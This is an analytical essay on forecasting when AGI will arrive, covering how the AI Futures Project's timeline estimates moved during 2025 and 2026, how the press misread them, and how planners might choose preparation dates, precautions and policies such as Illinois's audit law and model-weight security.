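How well projects go also depends on the field. The Muskrat Falls report concludes that fast, modular projects do best and slow, bespoke ones do worst, which fits the contrast between solar and nuclear plants. AI development has features of both. Companies repeatedly train new models and learn from each one, but if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, finding it would be highly bespoke work.

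Allowing for accelerants makes a large difference to the chance of early arrival, even if blockers are more likely. Suppose the invented forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI takes 1.6 times as long as she first thought, a 25% chance that she was right, and a 25% chance that it comes 1.6 times as fast. Her median moves from five years to about 5.7, but her chance of AGI within three years falls only from 26% to 24%.

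### Being only partly sure of a correction

All these doubts can go into one formula. Let p be the forecaster's probability that a correction applies to her forecast. Her chance of arrival within t years is then

(1 − p) × F(t) + p × C(t)

where F(t) is her original chance and C(t) is her chance if the correction applies. For multiplying every date by 1.6, the original chance within three years is 26% and the corrected one is 11%. If she thinks the correction is as likely as not to apply, she gets 0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 11%, or about 19%.

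| Probability that the correction applies | Median | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 years | 26% |
| 25% | 5.6 years | 22% |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 19% |
| 75% | 7.1 years | 15% |
| 100% | 8 years | 11% |

If she only half believes the correction, her median therefore isn't eight years. A forecaster who reports the full three-year shift while doubting the argument for it has overcorrected both numbers.

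Her p should be low if she mostly extended trends or has already allowed for delay, as Kokotajlo said he had in 2023. It should be higher if she imagined a sequence of breakthroughs and added up the time for each. If her forecast mixes the two methods, 50% seems a reasonable starting point, though that number can't be derived from studies of overruns.

Under the formula, she also keeps at least (1 − p) of her original early probability, however severe the correction. At p = 0.5, her chance of AGI within three years is still at least 13%, even if the correction adds a fixed three years and so makes early arrival impossible whenever it applies. To get that chance below 5%, she would have to be more than 80% sure that a correction this severe applies.

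## What happened to early and median estimates when forecasters revised them?

The AI Futures Project's medians for AGI moved about three years later during 2025, then moved earlier again in 2026. The estimated chance of early arrival fell and then rose over the same period, but it never became small. Early in 2026, when Kokotajlo's median was the latest it had been in five years, he still gave AGI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

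The table follows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI that must match top human experts. A year given without a month means the middle of that year, as in the AI Futures Project's own convention. The last row subtracts 1.5 years from January's dates because both men moved their forecasts about that much earlier in April.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Years away | Lifland's median | Years away |
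|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3.5 | 2038 | 14.5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3.2 | 2031 | 6.2 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | January 2035 | 9.0 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | 3.2 | mid-2033 | 7.2 |

Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 3.2 years away in both April 2025 and April 2026. Between those dates, that wait grew by half and then shrank back.

### The lengthening of 2025

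When the group released *AI 2027* in April 2025, it also published two versions of a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive, with medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model's reasoning might be confused or might leave something out. He was giving weight to a slower scenario, as in the fourth correction to the invented forecast.

By the middle of the year the group had updated the model, and the medians were now 2029 and 2030. A critic pointed out that these dates were years later than March 2027, when superhuman coders arrive in the story. Lifland replied that the updated model still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He thought the chance would be more than 10% even for someone who accepted the rest of the model but was confident that AI's progress on longer tasks had no built-in tendency to accelerate.

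In December the group replaced the model with one whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later. According to the AI Futures Project, a significant part of the difference came from the new model's assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

### The shortening of 2026

Three months later the group reversed direction and shortened its timelines. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

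Most of their reasons came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons had been growing faster than the two men expected. They had assumed a doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5 months.

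Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Tripling a time horizon takes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this revision accounts for about six months, or over a third, of the change in his median.

By August the group had found two more ways to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, and its dates moved only slightly earlier. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its preferred method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecaster subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals.

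Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The group also worked out a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which gives November 2027. Nobody knows the doubling time to within six weeks, and a difference of that size changes the date by half a year.

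The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later.

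In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By this the forecasters meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo's chance for the same date had been somewhere between 10% and 27%.

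The group lengthened its forecast in December 2025, partly because it had come to expect less help from AI in doing AI research. It shortened the forecast in November 2026 in response to METR's report that AI was helping a lot with that research.

But METR's evidence has gaps. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back. The case for steady acceleration also depends on models Anthropic had not released. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

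### Two wide forecasts

The *Broad Timelines* essay gives Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 and Ord's own in enough detail to compare their early probabilities as well as their medians. Forethought reports that Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms.

| Period | Kokotajlo's chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% |
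| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% |
| Later, or never | 24% |

In his forecast, AGI is most likely to arrive during the next term, which contains his median. But a government that planned only for that term would have nearly a two-in-three chance of planning for the wrong one.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years, about 20% within five, and 10% that it takes more than a century. Kokotajlo gives AGI a 28% chance over roughly the same three years, almost three times Ord's figure, though part of that gap comes from the difference in milestone. Ord points out that people with a forecast like his can truthfully say both that AI might transform the world in a few years and that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Two people who each say one of these things may therefore not disagree.

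Other forecasters' dates also depend heavily on definitions and conditions. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus forecast a "weakly general" AI for August 2028 and the first general AI system, a harder milestone that includes some robotics, for October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave 2047. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 under that assumption, its overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the experts'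 median without the assumption would be later than 2050.

### How waiting changes a forecast

A median can also move later without anyone learning anything except that AGI hasn't arrived yet. Take the invented forecaster with a median of five years, and suppose two years pass without AGI. She had given arrival in those two years a 13% chance. She now has to remove that 13% and scale up the rest of her forecast so that it adds up to 100% again. If she has waited s years, her chance of arrival in the next t years is

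(F(s + t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

After her two-year wait, her chance of AGI arriving in the next three years is (50% − 13%) / (100% − 13%), or 43%, up from 26% when she started. Meanwhile, her median date has moved from 5 to 5.7 years after she started.

| Years waited | Median date | Median wait from then | Chance in the next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 5.0 | 5.0 years | 26% |
| 1 | Year 5.1 | 4.1 years | 38% |
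| 2 | Year 5.7 | 3.7 years | 43% |
| 3 | Year 6.5 | 3.5 years | 44% |
| 5 | Year 8.6 | 3.6 years | 44% |
| 10 | Year 14.2 | 4.2 years | 40% |

Over two years, her median date for AGI moved more than eight months later, but her estimate of near-term risk rose by more than half. A news report that compared only the medians would miss that increase.

The forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive within the next three years stops rising after about four years. By then, the years she thought most likely have passed, and if AGI still hasn't arrived, she has to give more weight to slower timelines. After ten years, the probability has fallen to 40%, which is still well above where it began.

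Kokotajlo's forecast changes in the same way. If the current presidential term ends without AGI and he learns nothing else, his probability of AGI in the next term rises from 35% to 49% (35 divided by the remaining 72), and his median moves from December 2030 to early 2033. If the next term also ends without AGI, his probability for the following term is 35%.

These results depend on the shape of the forecast. A forecaster might think that AGI needs one more idea, which is equally likely to turn up in any year if it hasn't already. If her median were five years away, she would give a 34% chance of AGI within three years. After two years without AGI, she would still give 34% for the next three years, and her median date would be two years later than before.

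Real forecasters learn a great deal from how fast AI improves while they wait, so the wait alone explains very little of what happened in 2025. Kokotajlo's median moved by almost two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. If his forecast had been lognormal and as wide as the invented one, nine months without AGI would have moved the median by less than two months. Most of the shift therefore came from a change in his views.

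### One year in a headline

The group started drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that they set the scenario's timeline close to that median. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his most likely year. The title had 2027 in it, though the group explained in a footnote on the scenario's front page that the forecasters' medians were somewhat later than the story.

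In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. Some of the coverage compared this old mode with a new central estimate and also confused two forecasters. According to the AI Futures Project, its website showed dates calculated from Lifland's settings by default, and several newspapers attributed them to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

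Qubit went further and presented a central estimate as a minimum in *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), whose title means roughly "AI isn't developing fast enough, so the end of the world has to be postponed". The article said that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s *at the earliest*, and that superintelligence would not come until 2034. This leaves out the early part of the forecast. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for superintelligence was 2027 and his 90th was 2195.

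The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reasoned similarly in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that we probably won't see AGI this decade. That is defensible, since a median of December 2030 puts the chance of AGI this decade close to 50%. But Marcus also wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". Kokotajlo gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving in that term. Marcus can disagree with that estimate, but a later median doesn't support his claim.

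These readings affected people who influence policy. Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry that he had been sold the original date.

Ord had warned about this in his essay. He writes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will take it as a median. He expected some of this to happen in 2027, because many people had heard of the scenario and many outlets had reported it as a sharp prediction. He also thought the damage could spread from the forecasters to everyone who works on AI risk. If AGI comes in 2035, those people may have lost much of their influence by then, because the public will remember years of warnings in which nothing happened.

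One reader of *AI 2027* argued that most of the public would round a probability like 10% down to "it won't happen" or up to "it will". A vivid story about one year pushes people towards "it will", and they feel misled when that year passes without it happening.

The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, may cause the same problem. The text gives probabilities and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the title makes neither the uncertainty nor that assumption clear.

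### Is the slippage evidence against the forecasters?

Marcus thinks the postponement confirmed that the forecast was never based on a sound analysis of AI. He had called *AI 2027* a work of fiction when it came out, and he thought its main effect was to help AI companies raise money. It is reasonable to eventually stop listening to someone who keeps predicting an event and moving the date.

A missed date should count more heavily against a forecaster who gave a higher probability of arrival by then. The mid-2025 model gave a 60–75% chance that nobody would build a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. A sceptic who thought one almost impossible by then might have given 98%. If none has been built by that date, the odds that the model is right rather than the sceptic should fall by only about 25–40%, whereas an arrival in time should raise them by a factor of 12 to 20.

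A missed date would damage the group's credibility more after November. If "likely" means 60%, and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the odds that the group is a more reliable forecaster than an otherwise similar sceptic should fall by about 60%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, risked more of his credibility in early 2025 when he said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. If 2030 passes without one, that forecast will have been badly wrong, regardless of how he words later forecasts.

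The forecasts slipped repeatedly in only one year of the record. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year, and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier in each of the three updates after that. Lifland's estimate moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 before it first slipped. By their own later judgement, both men's larger mistake over the years was expecting AGI too late.

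The record does suggest a different fault, which is that Kokotajlo moved his median too little each time. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Kokotajlo's eleven revisions went earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer reversals would be about 5%. This is a rough test, because some of the revisions are tiny and the early medians are the group's reconstructions from other things he said. Mowshowitz had the same complaint about many of the people who shortened their timelines in November. He thought much of the METR report's message had been available for months, and that they were making up for having ignored it.

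The size of the jumps is weaker evidence, because a small change in probability can move a median by many years. Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 in 2018, and raised it to 40% in early 2020. The group estimates that this change moved his median by about twenty years, because he had spread the rest of his probability thinly over later decades. In the invented forecast, a ten-point change would move the median by about one year.

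In July 2022, Lifland moved his median from 2060 to about 2050, which shortened the wait by roughly a quarter. He also raised his chance of arrival by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, which would have mattered much more to anyone preparing for early arrival.

Critics raised a stronger objection to the 2025 model, which was that it had many settings no data could fix, so the forecasters could adjust them until the result matched their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but probably had done so to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free settings was a reason to distrust the forecast. The revisions support the criticism. The December model moved the estimated date for the automation of coding by three to five years, mostly through changes in how the group modelled progress. In April, Kokotajlo's impression of one new model accounted for a six-month change.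 The August methods agreed closely with one another, which is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the settings for all of them.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to use tidy problems rather than the messy ones researchers face. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

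This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding at Anthropic, but doesn't quite contradict it, because the two describe different companies. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. METR's estimate of faster progress also depends on an index of benchmark scores. If Naam is right about benchmarks, AI could be improving twice as fast as before on tests without improving that fast at research. In that case the November forecast would be too early, and the group would have to lengthen its timelines again.

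It may still be unclear at the end of 2027 whether the forecast was right, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies or governments do slow it that much, and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the forecasters can correctly say that this condition was not met. It will then be very hard to tell whether the forecast would have been right without the slowdown.

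## When should a plan follow the median, and when an earlier date?

A plan should follow the median only if being ready a year late does about as much harm as being ready a year early. If being late does more harm, the plan should aim for an earlier date. The ratio of the two harms determines which percentile of the forecast to use.

### Choosing a date to be ready by

Suppose a planner must choose a date, d, by which some preparation will be in place. If AGI arrives before d, each year after that until d adds a loss of u. If the preparation is in place first, each year of holding it before AGI arrives adds a loss of h.

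She can test any date by asking what would happen if she moved it one day later. With probability F(d), AGI has already arrived by then, and the extra day costs her a day's worth of u. With probability 1 − F(d), AGI hasn't arrived, and she saves a day's worth of h. She should keep moving the date back until the expected cost of another day equals the expected saving:

u × F(d) = h × (1 − F(d))

Rearranged, this is

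F(d) = h / (h + u)

If a year unprepared is as bad as a year of early readiness, the right-hand side is 1/2 and the best date is the median. If a year unprepared is nine times as bad, the right-hand side is 1/10 and the best date is the 10th percentile. The best date can also fall after the median. If a year of early readiness is three times as bad as a year unprepared, the best date is the 75th percentile, which is 8.6 years away for the invented forecaster.

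This is the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor who buys papers at $5 and sells them at $7 loses $2 on each sale she misses and $5 on each paper left over. She should stock only enough to meet the full demand on two days out of seven. In experiments, people facing this choice tend to order too close to the average demand. Planners may likewise choose a date too close to the median, even when they know that an error in one direction would do more harm than an error in the other.

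Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows the same result for forecasts. The median is the best single number when errors in both directions are equally bad, and another percentile is best when they aren't. He argues that asking for a "best" forecast means little unless the forecaster knows how errors will be penalized. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knew exactly how the price was generated reported its mean each day. Her average absolute error was slightly higher than that of a "pessimist" who predicted almost zero every time, because the median, rather than the mean, minimizes expected absolute error.

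The next table gives the best ready date, in years from now, for the invented forecaster and for each of the five corrections that move her median to eight years.

| Correction | Equal costs | Lateness costs 3 times as much | Lateness costs 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Stretch only the time beyond year 3 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Multiply by an uncertain factor | 8.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
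| Give 37% to a slower scenario | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Multiply every date by 1.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Add 3 years to every date | 8.0 | 5.9 | 4.8 |

If being ready too late is as bad as being ready too early, every correction that makes the median three years later also delays the plan by three years. If being late is nine times as bad, the same shift in the median can delay the plan by three years or not at all.

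The right tail has almost no effect on the calculation. Once the forecaster has decided where her first 10% of probability falls, the nine-to-one plan is the same whether the rest falls in the 2030s or the 2130s.

### Estimating the two costs

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, early preparation will still have produced trained staff and better ways of testing AI. On this view, u is large and h is small.

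They also give reasons to think that h is larger than it looks. Premature regulation can burden start-ups more than big companies, obstruct open-source development and discourage useful research. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, so a planner can easily leave them out.

Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument from lopsided costs can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. As u grows, h / (h + u) approaches zero and the ready date approaches today, so a planner who puts no limit on u is no longer using the forecast. When u is 999 times h, the invented forecaster should be ready in five months, and multiplying all her dates by 1.6 gives her only three more months.

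The ratio doesn't need to be exact, though. The invented forecaster's ready date is about 2.6 years away at a ratio of four to one, and 1.3 years away at 19 to one. A planner who knows only that the ratio is in that range can still narrow the date to a window of about 15 months, all of it well before the median.

### A single yes-or-no precaution

Some decisions don't involve choosing a date. A government might have to decide now whether to pay for a precaution that covers the next three years. If it costs C and would avert a loss of L should AGI arrive in that time, and the chance of that is p, the government should act if

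p × L > C

or, put another way, if p is greater than C/L. Weather forecasters use the same rule to decide when a warning is worth acting on. The median doesn't appear in it at all.

In his Forethought essay, Ord describes a mayor whose town is next to a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting in the coming year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because experts also consider that outcome credible. But the mayor should still take any precaution that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would avert.

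A later median often leaves this kind of decision unchanged. Multiplying every date by 1.6 lowers the invented forecaster's chance of AGI within three years from 26% to 11%, which reverses her decision only for precautions that cost between 11% and 26% of the loss they would avert. She should still take a precaution that costs 2% of the loss and still reject one that costs 40%. If she stretched only the time beyond year 3, the chance would stay at 26% and none of her decisions would change. If she added three years to every date, the chance would fall to zero and she should drop every precaution, however little it costs.

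### When it pays to wait for evidence

Both rules assume that the planner has to decide now. She may do better by waiting, if she would learn something in the meantime.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. She knows what the crops would earn, but not how valuable the forest is. If she waits, she can still clear it later if it turns out to be worth little, but if she clears it now and then learns that it was very valuable, she can't get it back. Waiting has value because she is uncertain and clearing is irreversible, but only if she will learn more in the meantime.

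McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions an investor might do best to wait until an irreversible project's benefits are twice its cost. By that standard, if waiting is safe, a precaution that barely passes the yes-or-no test isn't yet worth taking.

To be useful, evidence must also be able to change the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and averts a loss of 50 if AGI arrives within three years, so it is worth taking if the chance of that is above 20%. The invented forecaster thinks it equally likely that she should multiply all her dates by 1.6 or leave them alone. Her chance is 11% with the correction and 26% without it, which averages to about 19%, so she declines the precaution. If she could learn today whether the correction applies, she would take the precaution if it doesn't, for an expected gain of about 3 (26% of 50, minus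 the cost of 10). She has a one in two chance of that gain, so the evidence is worth about 1.5 to her, or 15% of the precaution's cost. But if the precaution averted a loss of 200, she would take it at either 11% or 26%, and the evidence would be worth nothing to her.

She has to weigh this against the risk that AGI arrives while she waits, which depends on the lead time, the time between starting a precaution and its taking effect. If the precaution works immediately, waiting a year leaves her unprotected during the first year, when AGI has only a 2% chance of arriving under her original forecast. If it takes two years to set up, waiting a year leaves her unprotected during the third year as well, when the chance is 14%, about six times as high.

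She has to start by the ready date minus the lead time. At nine to one, with a lead time of two years, she is already slightly late under her original forecast. If she multiplies every date by 1.6, she can wait about ten months, and if she adds three years, she can wait almost three years. With a lead time of five years, she should start now whichever correction she accepts.

Economists have found a similar effect for companies deciding when to build. According to *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, uncertainty discourages investment when projects are quick to complete, but when they take long enough, more uncertainty can encourage it, up to a point. The model is about profits, so it supports the direction of the effect for AGI but not its size.

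The OECD chapter points out that in climate policy, governments can neither recover what they spend on reducing emissions nor reverse the warming. Preparing for AGI looks much the same, so being unable to recover the money isn't enough reason to wait.

Ord thinks it would be a mistake to wait until the uncertainty is resolved, because that probably won't happen until AGI arrives, when only knee-jerk responses will be left. He is probably right that the uncertainty won't be fully resolved before then. Partial evidence does arrive earlier, as METR's findings did in November 2026, but a two-year preparation started only then would not be ready until late 2028, after Lifland's new median.

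The RAND report suggests signs that should make planners reconsider longer timelines, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Such a sign is useful only if it appears at least one lead time before AGI. The report also expresses caution about treating these signs as automatic triggers, since AI has already passed several remarkable milestones and no single one has caused a dramatic change in policy.

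### Colbourn's 10% deadline

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause on AGI, argued in 2026 that because AGI threatens everyone's life, the deadline for preventing catastrophe should be the year by which it has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the median. He thinks governments need to have agreed a treaty banning superintelligent AI by then. He used a combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi to put the 10% date at the end of 2026, and he thought moving it to 2027 would make things only slightly less urgent.

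Colbourn adapted an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He wrote that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more than it is doing about AGI.

Colbourn is right that the median is a bad deadline for anyone who thinks being ready late is far worse than being ready early. But choosing the 10% date also assumes a particular ratio of harms, because it is the best date only if being late is nine times as bad as being early. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what could go wrong either way with a treaty of this kind. If governments refuse to sign and keep developing AI, and this proves to be a mistake, the result is human extinction. If they halt development unnecessarily, they may lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind countries that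 don't sign or don't comply.

Colbourn's argument doesn't show that acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early. If he is right about the danger, the ratio is probably much higher, and he should choose an earlier percentile. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely and the lost benefits are large should choose a later one.

"Deadline" is also a misleading word for the 10th percentile, because a treaty that misses it will probably still be in time. The invented forecaster's 10% date is 1.8 years away. If governments took three years, she would still give them a 74% chance of finishing before AGI arrived. If nobody could negotiate a treaty before the 10% date, the planner should want it as soon as possible. Another campaigner for a pause has argued that a proposal depending on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth working on. A planner who already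 wants a treaty as soon as possible doesn't need to change the plan when the forecasts change slightly.

The 10% date is risky as a headline because, if the forecasts are accurate, nine out of ten such dates will pass without AGI. The reaction to *AI 2027* suggests that many people would see each one as a failed prediction. Publishing the date with its probability and the median would be safer.

### What were those forecasts about?

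Critics also objected that the forecasts Colbourn used were not really about AGI. Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the SAT (an American university admissions test), solve a set of Winograd schemas (language puzzles), and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A critic pointed out that a company could train one model on exactly these tasks and get a system that was good at little else. Metaculus's harder question adds programming and assembling a model car, among other things, but the critic thought it had the same weakness.

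Colbourn replied that the question requires a single unified system, which would have to be general enough for many other tasks. The critic answered that one neural network trained on four tasks is already a unified system, and that the rules don't forbid this. Colbourn accepted this but noted that nobody seemed to be doing it.

The critic was right about the wording, and the wording matters for the treaty. Colbourn's argument depends on AGI that can automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence, a step he added to his text after the criticism. None of the requirements tests that ability, so a 10% chance of meeting them by some date is not a 10% chance of the event he fears, which could be less likely or come later. The critic suggested forecasting automated AI research directly. Colbourn agreed that this ability mattered most but worried that by the time anyone could settle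 such a question, it would be too late to act.

The case for a treaty to prevent extinction also depends on the chance that AGI, once built, would cause extinction. One commenter doubted that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving that year, or more than a 10% chance of causing doom if it did. On those numbers, the risk for the year is at most 1%. By the yes-or-no rule, a measure that removed a 1% risk would still be worth taking if the loss were more than a hundred times the cost of the measure.

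### Disputed probabilities and other complications

Another commenter put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Colbourn's estimate for a single year was more than a thousand times higher. We can't use either rule to determine which estimate is right.

Suppose a planner gives half her weight to the invented forecast and half to a sceptic who thinks AGI is practically impossible for decades. Her combined forecast reaches 10% when the invented one reaches 20%, so at nine to one her ready date moves from 1.8 years to about 2.6. Including the sceptic moves her median decades away but delays her plan by only nine months.

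The ready-date rule also assumes that each extra year of error does as much harm as the last. If the harm instead grows with the square of the error, the best date is what Gneiting calls an expectile. For the invented forecaster, with the ratio still at nine to one, that date is 3.5 years away instead of 1.8, because the possibility of holding the preparation for decades now counts heavily. Stretching only the right tail, beyond year 3, made no difference before, but it now delays the plan to 5.2 years.

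Extinction doesn't fit the rule either, since it happens once and the loss doesn't grow with each year of lateness. For a single loss of size L, the planner can apply the yes-or-no rule each year. She should have the preparation in place in any year when the chance that AGI arrives, given that it hasn't already, is greater than h/L. If h/L is one in ten, the invented forecaster should be ready by the start of year 2, when her chance for the year rises from 2% to 11%. If she multiplies every date by 1.6, she doesn't need to be ready until the start of year 5. That delays her deadline by three years, compared with 1.1 years under the original rule.

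Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. If one prevents only half the harm of being unprepared, its benefit is half of u, and a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 4.5 to 1. The invented forecaster's ready date then moves later, from 1.8 years to 2.4 years.

For a yes-or-no precaution, the planner multiplies p by the chance that AGI would cause the loss and by the share of that risk the precaution removes. Suppose the chance of AGI within three years is 26%, the chance that it causes a catastrophe is 10%, and the precaution removes a fifth of that risk. The precaution then has about a 0.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it is worth taking only if the loss is more than about 190 times the cost of the precaution. If the forecaster makes all her timelines 1.6 times as long, the loss has to be more than about 450 times the cost.

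## Which safety and policy preparations depend on the chance of early arrival?

Preparations depend most on the chance of early arrival when they take years to set up and do little good if AGI arrives before they are ready. Protecting an AI company's models from foreign intelligence services is the clearest example, because it can require new buildings and new chips. Laws usually take a year or two. Some safety techniques already exist, and companies mostly need to decide to use them.

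### What a one-year delay costs

Illinois recently postponed one of these preparations. In May 2026 its legislature passed Senate Bill 315, the first state law to make the largest AI developers hire outside auditors every year to check whether they follow their own safety rules. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while they were amending the bill. The governor signed it on 6 July, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audits. (Some summaries still say that the law takes effect in 2027. Only two of its smaller parts do, a yearly disclosure statement and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk or about following the safety rules.)

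If AGI arrives in 2029, the audits will be running on either schedule. The postponement matters only if AGI arrives during 2027. In general, moving a measure from date d₁ to a later date d₂ costs

(F(d₂) − F(d₁)) × B

where F(t) is the chance of arrival within t years, as before, and B is the harm that the measure would have prevented at arrival.

The invented forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in her first year, roughly 2027. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028, so under that forecast the same postponement would add roughly 15 to 30 times as much risk. Suppose that AGI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe and that audits would remove a twentieth of that risk. Postponing the audits then adds a 1 in 9,000 chance of catastrophe under the invented forecast, and about 1 in 400 if the chance of AGI in 2027 is 50%.

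Each further year of delay would add more risk than the one before, so a legislature can't assume that a second delay would be harmless because the first one was. On the invented forecast, a second year of delay would add a 10% chance of AGI arriving without audits, and a third year would add another 14%. If the forecaster multiplies all her dates by 1.6, the first, second and third years of delay would add about 0.5%, 4% and 7%.

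### Securing model weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. In a 2024 report, RAND defined five security levels for protecting weights and warned that adequate protection would need investment "starting today". The highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

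Their draft standard keeps the weights on a network with no outside connections, inside enclaves that physically limit how fast data can leave, so even an intruder who got past every other defence would struggle to get a large model out. The standard also requires shielded buildings, vetted staff, and chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor.

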